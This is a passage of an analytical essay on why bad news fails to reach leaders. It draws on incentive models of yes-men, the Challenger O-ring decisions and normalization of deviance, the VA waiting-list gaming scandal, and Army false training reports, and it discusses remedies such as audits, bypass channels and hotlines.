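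2. She can't observe his effort, and nobody will ever learn the true answer. All she has to compare his estimate with is her own rougher one.
3. She therefore pays him more the closer his estimate comes to hers. This does encourage work, because two good estimates of the same thing tend to be close together.
4. But if he can guess what she thinks, he earns more by moving his report toward it.

Suppose the chief executive believes that a clinic sees 90 percent of patients in time. The regional director investigates and finds that the figure is 60 percent, but he has a good idea of what she believes, so he reports 75. If she gives his figure and her own equal weight, she settles on 82.5. If he had reported 60, she would have settled on 75. She has counted her own opinion twice and thinks she has independent support for it.

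Prendergast shows that a company may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. Their objection to the theory is fair, but it helps little in practice because few performance reviews resemble optimal contracts. Competition between colleagues can cause the same problem. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that when a company ranks its employees against one another, they may make investment decisions that conform too closely to preconceived notions.

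*Why Yes Men* also points out that the theory predicts the wrong behavior in bosses. A boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them.

Some evidence of this kind of shading comes from outside the laboratory. Latham compared secret American estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with credible figures that became available after the Cold War. More hawkish presidents received estimates that erred further on the high side, and the pattern was stronger for long-range forecasts, which take longer to prove wrong. Only the president and a few senior officials saw these reports, so the agencies probably weren't slanting them to persuade the public. Latham measured hawkishness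 partly from speeches that presidents made before they had security clearance, so the intelligence reports can't have shaped those speeches. But only nine presidents served during the Cold War, and Latham accepts that the study can't completely rule out worse relations with the Soviet Union under hawkish presidents as an explanation.

Analysts can also misjudge the person they are trying to please. George Carver was one of two CIA analysts who eventually briefed Lyndon Johnson on the higher guerrilla numbers. When he saw the president's face darken, Carver thought his career was over, but Johnson thanked him.

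### The price of an early warning

Unlike Prendergast's employee, a clinic manager has a stake in what he finds, because it concerns his own work. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, examine what an organization must give up to get an honest warning from someone in that position.

In one model, a manager runs a project and chooses how hard to work, which his boss can't see. Partway through, he privately learns the project's chance of success. He gives the boss a figure, and she decides whether to cancel the project. If she doesn't, everyone eventually sees whether it succeeded.

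If the boss never cancels a project or interferes with it, the manager has no reason to withhold bad news. She pays him a bonus for success and nothing for failure, whatever he told her along the way, so warning her doesn't reduce his bonus. She can still use the warning to arrange a backup.

Warnings are harder to reward when a leader acts on them in a way that changes the result. If she cancels a project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her only evidence of how hard its manager worked. He also loses his chance of a bonus, so she has to pay him for the warning. Suppose a manager gets 100 if his project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the leader wants to cancel any project with less than a 30 percent chance of success. She must then pay 30 for a warning. A manager whose project has a 20 percent chance expects only 20 from keeping quiet, so he speaks up,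 while one whose project has a 40 percent chance expects 40 and carries on.

But a lazy manager is more likely to have a failing project, so paying for warnings also rewards laziness. To keep managers working, the boss has to raise the bonus for success, and the payment for warnings rises with it. Levitt and Snyder's formulas give the size of the increases. Suppose a lazy manager's project is equally likely to have any chance of success between 0 and 100 percent, and hard work raises the average chance from 50 to 67 percent.

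| The boss cancels projects with a chance below | Bonus for success | Payment for an honest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | 100 | None needed |
| 30 percent | 128 | 38 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 100 |

If she gains as much from a success as she loses from a failure, she would like to cancel every project with less than a 50 percent chance of success. But that doubles the bonus, so Levitt and Snyder find that she should commit to continuing some projects that she expects to lose money on. If she can't make that promise credible, she may be better off not asking for warnings.

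A chief executive who follows the usual advice not to shoot the messenger may still hear little, because managers expect her to step in and take the outcome out of their hands. Levitt and Snyder mention that a boss's promise not to interfere can be believable because she is too busy to break it. They admit that their evidence for the model is only anecdotal. The model also leaves out fear and loyalty, which matter to real subordinates.

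For gaming, it matters what she does with the warning. If a clinic manager admits to 60 percent and she sends another doctor, the clinic's later figures no longer show how well he was managing. If she phones patients to check the figure, she learns more without changing anything. She can't easily pay managers for confessing to false records without making false records more attractive, though Levitt and Snyder note that honor codes often punish people less if they come forward.

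### Testing the remedies

If warnings disappear because they pass through too many people with a stake in them, then routes with fewer people, or people with less at stake, should work better. Downs wrote in 1964 that leaders need overlapping channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to check how much the official channel distorts information. His 1967 book added that officials can discount reports for the sender's known bias.

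The earlier calculation shows roughly what each is worth. The chief executive again starts at 20 percent and hears nothing, but this time she judges the channel correctly.

| Channel | Chance that a warning arrives | Chance of widespread gaming after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, each with p = 0.7 | 24% | 16% |
| Two separate chains of this kind | 42% | 13% |
| A bypass with one person, p = 0.7 | 70% | 7% |

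The top row already includes discounting, which protects the leader from false comfort but gives her no new facts. Discounting works better against shading, because she can scale a softened warning back up if she knows how much people soften. But she will then read an honest report as worse than it is, so once people know she does this, the honest ones have to soften their reports too. The bypass helps more than a second full chain, provided people are as willing to use it as they are to tell their own manager.

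Whether an independent audit removes the incentive to hide bad news depends on who hires the auditor. Levitt and Snyder note that an auditor who had no part in the work has no reason to hide bad news. But in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to submit audits of their emissions, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, they assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

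Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

This is strong evidence that self-interest, and not just noise, distorts reports. The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements resemble a remedy Tullock favored, reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning. An auditor is only one step from the factory, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an honest audit that had to pass up through four levels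 of a company.

The evidence on hotlines is larger in scale but weaker in design. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used well over a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, which suggests that silence is not good news. A company one standard deviation higher in its use of the system had about 7 percent fewer lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements over the next three years.

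Because nobody assigned those hotlines at random, companies where staff report freely may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a lack of reports as a good sign. If three of the clinic chain's regions each send a dozen reports a year and the fourth sends none, the chief executive should probably visit the fourth.

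## Normalization of deviance: when nobody thinks there is anything to report

If the chief executive does visit the silent region, she may find that nobody there is frightened or hiding anything. The staff may have used the notebook for so long that they no longer think it worth mentioning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind this "normalization of deviance" and developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

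Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary and a secondary as backup, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. NASA recovered the boosters after nearly every flight, and engineers had been finding burned O-rings since 1981.

### How burned seals became acceptable

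Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. The design's original standard therefore allowed no erosion. The table shows four important departures from that standard.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began testing how to apply it; nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the next flight |
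| February 1984 | Erosion in two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in a laboratory test |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time, after the coldest launch so far (53°F at the joint) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
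| April 1985 | One primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and never sealed; its backup had eroded by 0.032 inch but held | Marshall blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |

The 1984 calculation gave engineers a new standard, so they could now ask whether damage stayed under 0.090 inch as well as why gas was reaching the rings. The margin was only about 5 percent, but Marshall's tracking system recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches."

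In an 18-page analysis written after the January 1985 flight, Thiokol named cold as a likely factor. Only one page reached the top-level review. That page did not mention temperature and described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy." It cited the 1984 review, so an earlier decision to accept damage became a reason to accept more.

"Redundancy" was an odd reason to give, because Marshall had officially stopped relying on the secondary ring in December 1982. Pressure bent the joint open, and the ring could then lose contact. Booster managers still believed the ring would work in all but the worst cases.

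The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally requires someone to resolve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it for every later flight. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that a prediction that had failed for one kind of joint was suspect for the other kind too. Mulloy replied that the leak test on the damaged joint had used too little air pressure, so a ring that could never have sealed had passed.

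At higher test pressures, the air blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through to the O-rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure on the boosters' nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with O-ring damage there rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Engineers therefore expected erosion and took finding it as a sign that they understood the joint.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls this a routine signal. Other warnings were mixed signals, because several flights without damage often followed a damaged one. The cold in January 1985 was a weak signal, because engineers had no proof that it had caused the damage and did not expect such a cold spell again. Vaughan thinks the first decision to accept an anomaly mattered most. One manager told her that "you can't go back" once you have accepted the first one.

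### The three parts of Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan uses "normalization" to mean that the engineers and managers who assessed the boosters first saw something as a sign of danger, then analyzed it, and then officially reinterpreted it as acceptable. Each decision seemed correct and rather unremarkable at the time, and the people making them did not notice that together they kept moving the limit in one direction.

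She uses the term "culture of production" for the pressures that made this look like ordinary good work. NASA had won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent flights, so engineers knew without being told that the schedule mattered. NASA's older technical culture also required quantitative arguments in launch reviews, so an engineer with a hunch needed numbers but could not interrupt the schedule for the tests that might have produced them. There were also so many procedures that people who had followed every one felt they had done everything they could for safety.

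NASA's division of labor and hierarchy created structural secrecy, keeping the problem from people who might have judged it differently. Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle program, one level above Marshall's project managers. Each project had to log its flight anomalies and submit them through his office. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that the booster project had not logged O-ring erosion because it "was not considered to be an anomaly." Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the erosion in detail in August 1985, but the briefing bypassed Aldrich. The budget for new booster casings also bypassed him, and he said it would have shown him that something was going on.

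AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a note from an American health agency, describes this part of the theory as "a tendency toward secrecy within silos." That phrase suggests people were keeping secrets, but Vaughan's term doesn't require that. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she writes that the group's commitment to its past decisions would not have been enough to explain what happened, and that the pressures and the secrecy made its beliefs last.

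### The night before the launch

Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference on the evening of January 27. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to discuss it privately, took about thirty, and came back recommending a launch.

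Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers who argued hardest against launching. Six months earlier he had warned Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order." In *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly recalls that people on the call repeatedly asked him to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Once the line was on mute, the general manager, Jerry Mason, said, "We have to make a management decision." Mason later told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted without giving the engineers a say.

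The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. It also saw a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of passing them upward. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, confirmed that he had decided not to take the dispute to the next level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

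Vaughan accepts that the information stopped at Marshall but disputes the reason. She began her research expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers," she told Hond (2025) in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the National Archives, she found that the engineers who protested that night had repeatedly recommended flying in earlier years. She also points out that NASA could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees. Managers who thought the launch dangerous could have removed some of the risk by waiting those few hours. That is a good argument that they sincerely believed the launch was safe, although even 50 degrees would have been colder than Thiokol's limit.

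Parts of the commission's own report support her. The commission wrote that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe the erosion risk was critical. Boisjoly himself had partly accepted the damage. He testified that tests of how the rings behaved in the first 170 milliseconds had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances."

The best evidence that the mistake was honest may be that nobody graphed O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. The night before the launch, people compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53 and 75 degrees. Across all the flights, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger had been damaged on all 4 flights at 63 degrees or below and on 3 of the 20 at 66 or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would have had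 about a 1 in 300 chance of all being among the seven damaged ones. That is a strong pattern, even though people who look for patterns after a disaster usually find one. Concealment doesn't explain why nobody drew the graph, because the engineers who wanted to stop the launch had the most to gain from it.

Two of Vaughan's other claims are more doubtful. She says that some engineers on the call favored launching and that the commission heard only from opponents. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol ever spoke in favor of launching, though he acknowledged that some later said they would support the decision. These accounts could both be true if the supporters kept quiet. Vaughan also says that NASA's managers followed every launch rule, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that Marshall was required to report launch constraints to the level above and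 did not.

Boisjoly's main complaint was that the burden of proof had been reversed. A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready, but that night the engineers had to show that it would fail. Lund, who changed his vote, said much the same, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His testimony is more credible because it reflects badly on him. NASA normally demanded numbers, but the lack of data below 53 degrees would ordinarily have counted against a launch.

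Vaughan's account is a good explanation of the years from 1981 to 1985, when the engineers and managers mostly agreed, but a weaker one of the final night, when managers heard an explicit warning and argued it down.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, found that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in the loss of the shuttle and its crew at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that the working engineers gave the higher probabilities and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

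His figures for the shuttle's main engines show that engineers could also be very optimistic, at least about an engine their own company made. NASA management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Before Challenger's last flight, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely, but they were much weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 percent. Since 24 safe flights were likely in both cases, they could hardly show which estimate was right.

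Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan disagrees. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette,'" she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argues that engineering analysis and past success had both convinced people that flying was safe. She is right that they had an analysis, but Feynman had examined it and found a formula fitted to data points that lay off the curve by as much as a factor of two in either direction.

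Feynman also objected to the term "safety factor." Officials said they had a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third as far as it could before failing. He replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack.

### How it differs from willful blindness and rule-breaking

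The people who assessed the boosters inspected the recovered rings, measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and wrote reports about it. But their judgment of what the damage meant had changed, so burned rings no longer looked wrong to them. They were not willfully blind, because they had no suspicion to avoid confirming.

One way to tell willful blindness from normalization is by how a person would react to the evidence. A chief executive who canceled an audit would see what she had feared, while someone who had normalized the practice would say they already knew about it. When Rogers asked Mulloy whom he had told about the O-rings, Mulloy answered, "Everyone, sir." The commission found this disturbing because the reviews for Challenger's flight did not mention the problem. Mulloy may have been protecting himself, but he could also have been sincere if he thought the erosion was already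 well known.

Self-deception is harder to rule out, because it and normalization of deviance both end in a sincere belief. People under pressure to keep a schedule presumably wanted the O-rings to be safe. The records contain the reasons they gave each other, but we can't tell from them how much that wish influenced their judgment.

Many people now use "normalization of deviance" to mean that staff get used to breaking rules. SuperSummary, a study-guide site, says that people come to see rules as stupid or cumbersome and set them aside. Hond's article describes the deviations at NASA as departures from "safety protocols." Even *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) bases the concept on people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences.

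In Vaughan's account, the deviance was in the joint, which did not perform as its designers had predicted, while the people conformed to NASA's procedures and culture. Stricter enforcement may help when nurses skip a step on a checklist, but it does little when the approved procedure itself leads people to accept the danger. An outsider might help more, but the Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call.

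### From workaround to target

The shuttle records contain a case close to metric gaming, involving turbine blades in the main engines. American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA had trouble with cracks, and people there eventually argued that only a completely broken blade should count. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. The new definition made the record look perfect without making the blades any stronger, though inspections might have caught the cracks in time.

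A clinic can drift in a similar way. Suppose the scheduler first used the notebook because the booking system broke down one morning, rather than because of the clinic manager's plea about his figures. She writes eleven names on paper and enters them two days later. The recorded waits are a little shorter than the actual ones, and nobody complains. The next time she runs out of appointments, she uses the notebook again.

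A year later she trains a new colleague and shows him what she now calls the pending list. If no appointment is free within 14 days, he writes the patient's name down and enters it when one opens up. He has never seen anyone do it differently, so as far as he knows, a patient's wait begins when he types in the request.

Head office then sets the clinic's next target at 96 percent, one point above the 95 percent recorded last year. The doctors can still see only 120 of 200 patients in time, so the clinic must keep 72 names a month in the notebook to meet the target, up from 60 when the target was 90 percent. A manager who gave up the notebook would now miss the target by 36 points instead of 30.

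The clinic resembles Challenger in several respects. In both cases, people judge each departure against the last one they accepted, take the absence of trouble as permission to continue, and stop reporting the practice once it has an ordinary name. But the clinic's target makes the departure compulsory, which NASA's limits did not.

But the engineers believed their analysis and presented it to rooms full of colleagues, while people who game a metric often know that the number is false. The first scheduler knew when her patients had called. She and her manager also gain from the figure, whereas no engineer gained from a burned ring. Sedlar and colleagues excluded finance and other settings without obvious physical danger from their review because the motives there are likely to differ. The popular meaning of "normalization of deviance" probably fits most metric gaming better than Vaughan's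 does.

The evidence differs too. Engineers got the O-rings back and could measure the damage, whereas the notebook destroys the record of the true wait. The harm at the clinic is also harder to notice than an explosion, because patients who wait too long get sicker one at a time, and nobody may connect their cases.

The first scheduler at the clinic is gaming the metric, while her trainee has only learned a procedure. The chief executive can get some idea of which is happening from how openly staff talk about it. They have probably normalized the pending list if they explain it cheerfully to a visitor or keep it in the training folder, but not if they put the notebook in a drawer when the regional director arrives. An anonymous hotline won't produce a report from the trainee, because he doesn't think there is anything to report.

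### Can anyone detect it before a disaster?

The main objection to the concept is that people usually apply it after something has gone wrong. Any complex organization tolerates many small anomalies, often rightly, because engineers learn that some are harmless. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the one that mattered and trace how people came to accept it. To show that normalization causes disasters, someone would also have to count the accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone.

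The research so far doesn't do this. Sedlar and colleagues found 147 papers on the topic and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. They did not use a standard tool to assess the quality of the literature because most of it was conceptual, and they call their framework preliminary. The papers commonly mention production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences, but their agreement is weak evidence because the writers all started from Vaughan's book.

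Vaughan gives a partial answer in *NASA Revisited* (2006), where she recalls predicting another accident in the last paragraph of her book because the causes were still in place. The foam problem that doomed Columbia in 2003 was familiar too. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and the program manager said, "We were comfortable with it." Still, the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight implied a 63 percent chance of losing a shuttle in the next hundred flights, so predicting another accident didn't require a theory of culture.

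The board that investigated the Columbia accident endorsed her explanation, but this is not independent confirmation, because she joined its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, wrote most of the relevant chapter. Forty years after Challenger, she told Hond about a NASA lunch held after the report, where a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again." People inside NASA seem to have recognized themselves in the account, but only after a second crew had died.

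Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013), as Sedlar and colleagues report, counted the anomalies recorded on each shuttle mission and found that the numbers fell in the years before both disasters. They think people had probably stopped recording familiar problems, not solved them. The count alone can't prove that, since it would also have fallen if people had been solving the problems.

A company could tell the two explanations apart by keeping its original definitions and having an outsider apply them to a sample of current work. At the clinic with the notebook, an outsider who counted each wait from the day the patient asked would still get about 60 percent, whatever the staff now call the list.

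## Gaming that senior leaders had already been told about

Suppose the outsider's figure of 60 percent reaches the clinic chain's chief executive in writing, and she sends every regional director a memo forbidding notebooks. She could no longer say she did not know about the gaming. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, sent a similar memo in 2010, four years before its waiting times became a national scandal.

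### The date the patient wanted

The VA judged its hospitals partly by how many patients got an appointment within 30 days, and later within 14. For much of this period it counted from the "desired date," the day the patient or doctor wanted the visit. That is reasonable, because a patient who asks for a June appointment and gets one hasn't really waited. But the scheduler entered the desired date, and her clinic looked better if it matched the appointment date.

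In 2008 a workgroup from several regions listed the ways staff made waits look shorter. It wrote the list for consultants who visited hospitals, and suggested how to detect most of the tricks. The list includes both methods that the invented clinics used: keeping requests in a log book until an appointment opens up, and telling patients to call back another month.

On April 26, 2010, William Schoenhard, a deputy under secretary responsible for the health system's operations, sent the list to the directors of all the VA's regional networks. In *Inappropriate Scheduling Practices*, Schoenhard (2010) used the term "gaming strategies" and wrote that "these practices will not be tolerated." He ordered immediate action and warned that staff might have invented new tricks since 2008.

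One trick on the list is to change the desired date. Suppose a doctor wants to see a patient again in three weeks, on March 22. The scheduler searches from that date and finds the first free appointment on May 10, which is 49 days late. She exits without saving, starts again, enters May 10 as the desired date and books that day. The system now shows a wait of zero days. The workgroup advised checking for this by comparing the desired date with the doctor's notes, which would still show the three-week interval.

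Another trick restarts the clock on a patient's wait. A new patient calls on March 1, and the first real opening is on April 20, 50 days later. The scheduler enters a visit for March 25 without telling him. When he doesn't appear, she books him for April 20, and the system counts only the 26 days from March 25. She can also cancel the March visit herself, but she has to record it as "cancelled by patient," because a cancellation by the clinic wouldn't restart the clock. The workgroup suggested auditing random appointments. An auditor who found several of these cancellations could phone the patients and ask whether they had canceled.

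The workgroup's simplest test was to check a clinic's appointment calendar. If a clinic reports that it sees everyone within 30 days but has no free appointment in the next 30 days, it may well be gaming the metric, although it could also be opening for extra hours or paying outside doctors.

### From the memo to the scandal

Senators questioned Schoenhard about scheduling in 2012. In April 2014, news reports alleged that a secret waiting list at the VA's Phoenix hospital might have contributed to the deaths of at least 40 patients. The next month, Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, told a Senate committee that he had not seen the 2010 memo. Robert Petzel, the under secretary for health, said he knew of it and that the department had worked hard to root out the abuses, according to Military Times' *2010 VA memo targeted ‘inappropriate’ patient scheduling practices* (2014).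 If both men told the truth, the memo itself got no higher than the under secretary.

The Department of Veterans Affairs then sent staff to 731 hospitals and clinics, where they conducted 3,772 interviews in about three weeks. According to the summary of its *Access Audit* (2014), 8 percent of scheduling staff kept appointment requests outside the official systems, and at least one person did so at 70 percent of facilities. The auditors asked about this twice, and the summary combines figures from both times. The first time, 8 percent of staff said yes, including at least one person at 77 percent of facilities. The second time, the figures were 7 percent and 70 percent.

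The 70 percent mostly follows from the 8 percent, so it doesn't show that most hospitals ran secret lists. A "facility" here means a hospital together with its clinics, and the auditors had answers from about 23 schedulers at each. If every scheduler had an 8 percent chance of keeping an unofficial list, about 85 percent of facilities (1 − 0.92²³) would have at least one who did among those 23. More than a quarter of the schedulers said yes at only 3 or 4 percent of facilities. Some of the reported lists may also have been legitimate, because the questionnaire didn't distinguish between permitted and forbidden ones.

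In answer to another question, 13 percent of schedulers said they had been instructed to enter a desired date other than the one the patient asked for. If these schedulers had been spread randomly across facilities, the auditors would have found at least one at about 95 percent of them, but they found one at only 76 percent. The instructions seem to have been more common at some facilities than at others, as one would expect if they came from particular supervisors. Again, not all the instructions were improper, since a doctor's date could override the patient's.

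The Department of Veterans Affairs warned that it had not tested the questionnaire beforehand and that the results could not establish deliberate deception. The results may also understate the problem. Two schedulers in Tucson later said that when Phoenix was in the news, managers had told staff to get rid of any unofficial waiting lists.

### Staff who did not call it gaming

The VA Office of Inspector General (2016), the department's internal watchdog, investigated the hospital in Manchester, New Hampshire. It found that entering the next available appointment as the desired date had been a well-known and accepted practice, possibly until early 2012. Staff mostly described it as standard procedure. An assistant to a senior manager first said that people had been "gaming" the date and that "it happened everywhere." He then said he didn't consider it gaming, because "that was just the way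 the system was set up." He may have come to see the practice as normal, or he may have become more guarded because he was talking to an investigator.

Manchester's cardiology service was short of staff and had a backlog, but over one year it recorded 99 percent of patients as seen within 14 days of their desired date. The share was 37 percent when counted from the day the scheduler created the appointment. A nurse manager who was suspicious of the good figures asked about them, and a colleague said she entered the appointment date as the desired date for everything. When the nurse manager pointed out that cardiology wouldn't get more staff if it didn't seem to have a problem, the colleague replied, "We'll get in trouble otherwise."

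In Tucson, managers knew about the gaming before Schoenhard sent his memo. An employee complained to the regional office in February 2010, and its reviewers confirmed within weeks that scheduling practices had misrepresented the hospital's performance, according to another report by the VA Office of Inspector General (2016). The hospital said it had retrained all its schedulers. But a regional audit in January 2012 found that 57 percent of the hospital's appointments had a desired date identical to the appointment date. Some patients do get the day they want, but the auditors thought the region's similar average was artificially high. In 2014 several schedulers said they had learned in training to make the two dates match.

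One scheduler said that when she asked why they were gaming the system, she was told that the numbers went to Washington and had to show that the hospital was seeing veterans promptly. The hospital's most senior leader told investigators that he was not aware of any gaming there. That is hard to accept unless he meant that the gaming had stopped, because he had sent the regional office a final response to its 2010 review.

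### Why the memo changed so little

The memo did have some effect. At Durham, North Carolina, the VA Office of Inspector General (2016) concluded that the use of the next available date had "greatly diminished" after the memo. But Durham's leaders did not order formal training for schedulers until late 2012, and one specialty clinic's records for a single day in May 2014 still showed a wait of zero for all 196 appointments.

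Schoenhard banned the tricks, but the target remained and soon became harder to meet. Appraisals of three Durham employees used a 30-day rule until September 2010 and a 14-day rule from October, six months after the memo. The 2014 audit called the 14-day target "simply not attainable" and blamed the department's leaders for imposing it before they knew what it would require. Schedulers rated a lack of appointments as a bigger obstacle than poor training or old software. A scheduler who followed the memo would therefore often miss the target. One Tucson doctor said supervisors had repeatedly reprimanded her scheduler for not changing desired dates.

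The VA also relied on hospital directors to certify their own hospitals' compliance. In January 2011, Manchester's director incorrectly certified that patients were choosing their desired dates without regard to what was available. A confidential source recalled an assistant asking a morning meeting, "We're not doing any of this, right?" Everyone said no, and the assistant said they were good. Another employee said that she had handled the certification and had reviewed the hospital's practices for it, so the source's account may be unfair to Manchester, but her review did not prevent the false certification.

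Some people never received the memo, or received contradictory instructions. An assistant service chief at Durham had never seen it, and a scheduler there said that a nursing supervisor discouraged her when she tried to find a copy. A regional official responsible for Tucson believed that schedulers had wrongly learned to use the next available date from a document on the national Systems Redesign website. The Systems Redesign office had set up the 2008 workgroup, so headquarters may have been teaching a practice that it had also banned.

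The rule was also confusing. Manchester's chief of medicine had thought that if a scheduler offered May 10 and the patient said that was fine, May 10 counted as the date she wanted, and said this was the generally accepted norm. Better training could have cleared that up. The target and the self-certification probably mattered more, because even a scheduler who understood the rule would have had a reason to break it, and an outsider would have been unlikely to notice.

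A memo like Schoenhard's can also protect its senders, since headquarters can later show that it forbade gaming. Nothing suggests that he wrote it for that purpose, and an official who only wanted to protect himself would hardly have attached eight pages on what to look for. But he sent those pages to managers whose own results would look worse if they used them.

### More training than the calendar allows

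US Army officers knew about false reports without any memo from headquarters. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how officers routinely certify training that nobody has completed. Wong and Gerras, both retired officers who taught or did research at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains, majors, Pentagon staff and former battalion and brigade commanders.

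A 2002 War College study found that higher headquarters required a total of 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at companies preparing for deployment at 16 locations and found none where they could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks. Units still reported almost 100 percent compliance.

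One captain said a nine-man squad completed an online course by having "the smartest dude" take it nine times and print a certificate for each man. Officers also made up dates for the quarterly counseling sessions their supervisors were supposed to hold. The officer, the supervisor and the supervisor's superior signed the form, and nobody objected as long as the dates didn't fall on a weekend.

Many discussions began with firm denials. After about 20 minutes the officers would start to hint that these weren't true, and once they had admitted to some false reporting, they gave examples more freely. A skeptic could say that the interviewers kept pressing until they heard what they expected, but the study's main claim has support apart from the interviews. If the requirements took 297 days and commanders had 256, reports that units had met all of them could not have been true. The study doesn't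 give the share of officers who lied, or how often they did.

The people who received the reports knew they were unreliable. When Wong and Gerras asked a staff officer at the Pentagon whether units sent in inaccurate data, he said, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." Most of the former battalion commanders admitted that many of the reports they had received were probably too optimistic. Senior officers didn't need their subordinates to warn them, because they had learned about the practice before they were promoted. Wong and Gerras call the result "mutually agreed deception."

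### How an open secret lasts

Officers at every level knew about the Army's false reports, but the Army did not officially acknowledge them. An open secret like this can last partly because everyone can know something without knowing that everyone else knows it. Game theorists use "common knowledge" for the stronger condition, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

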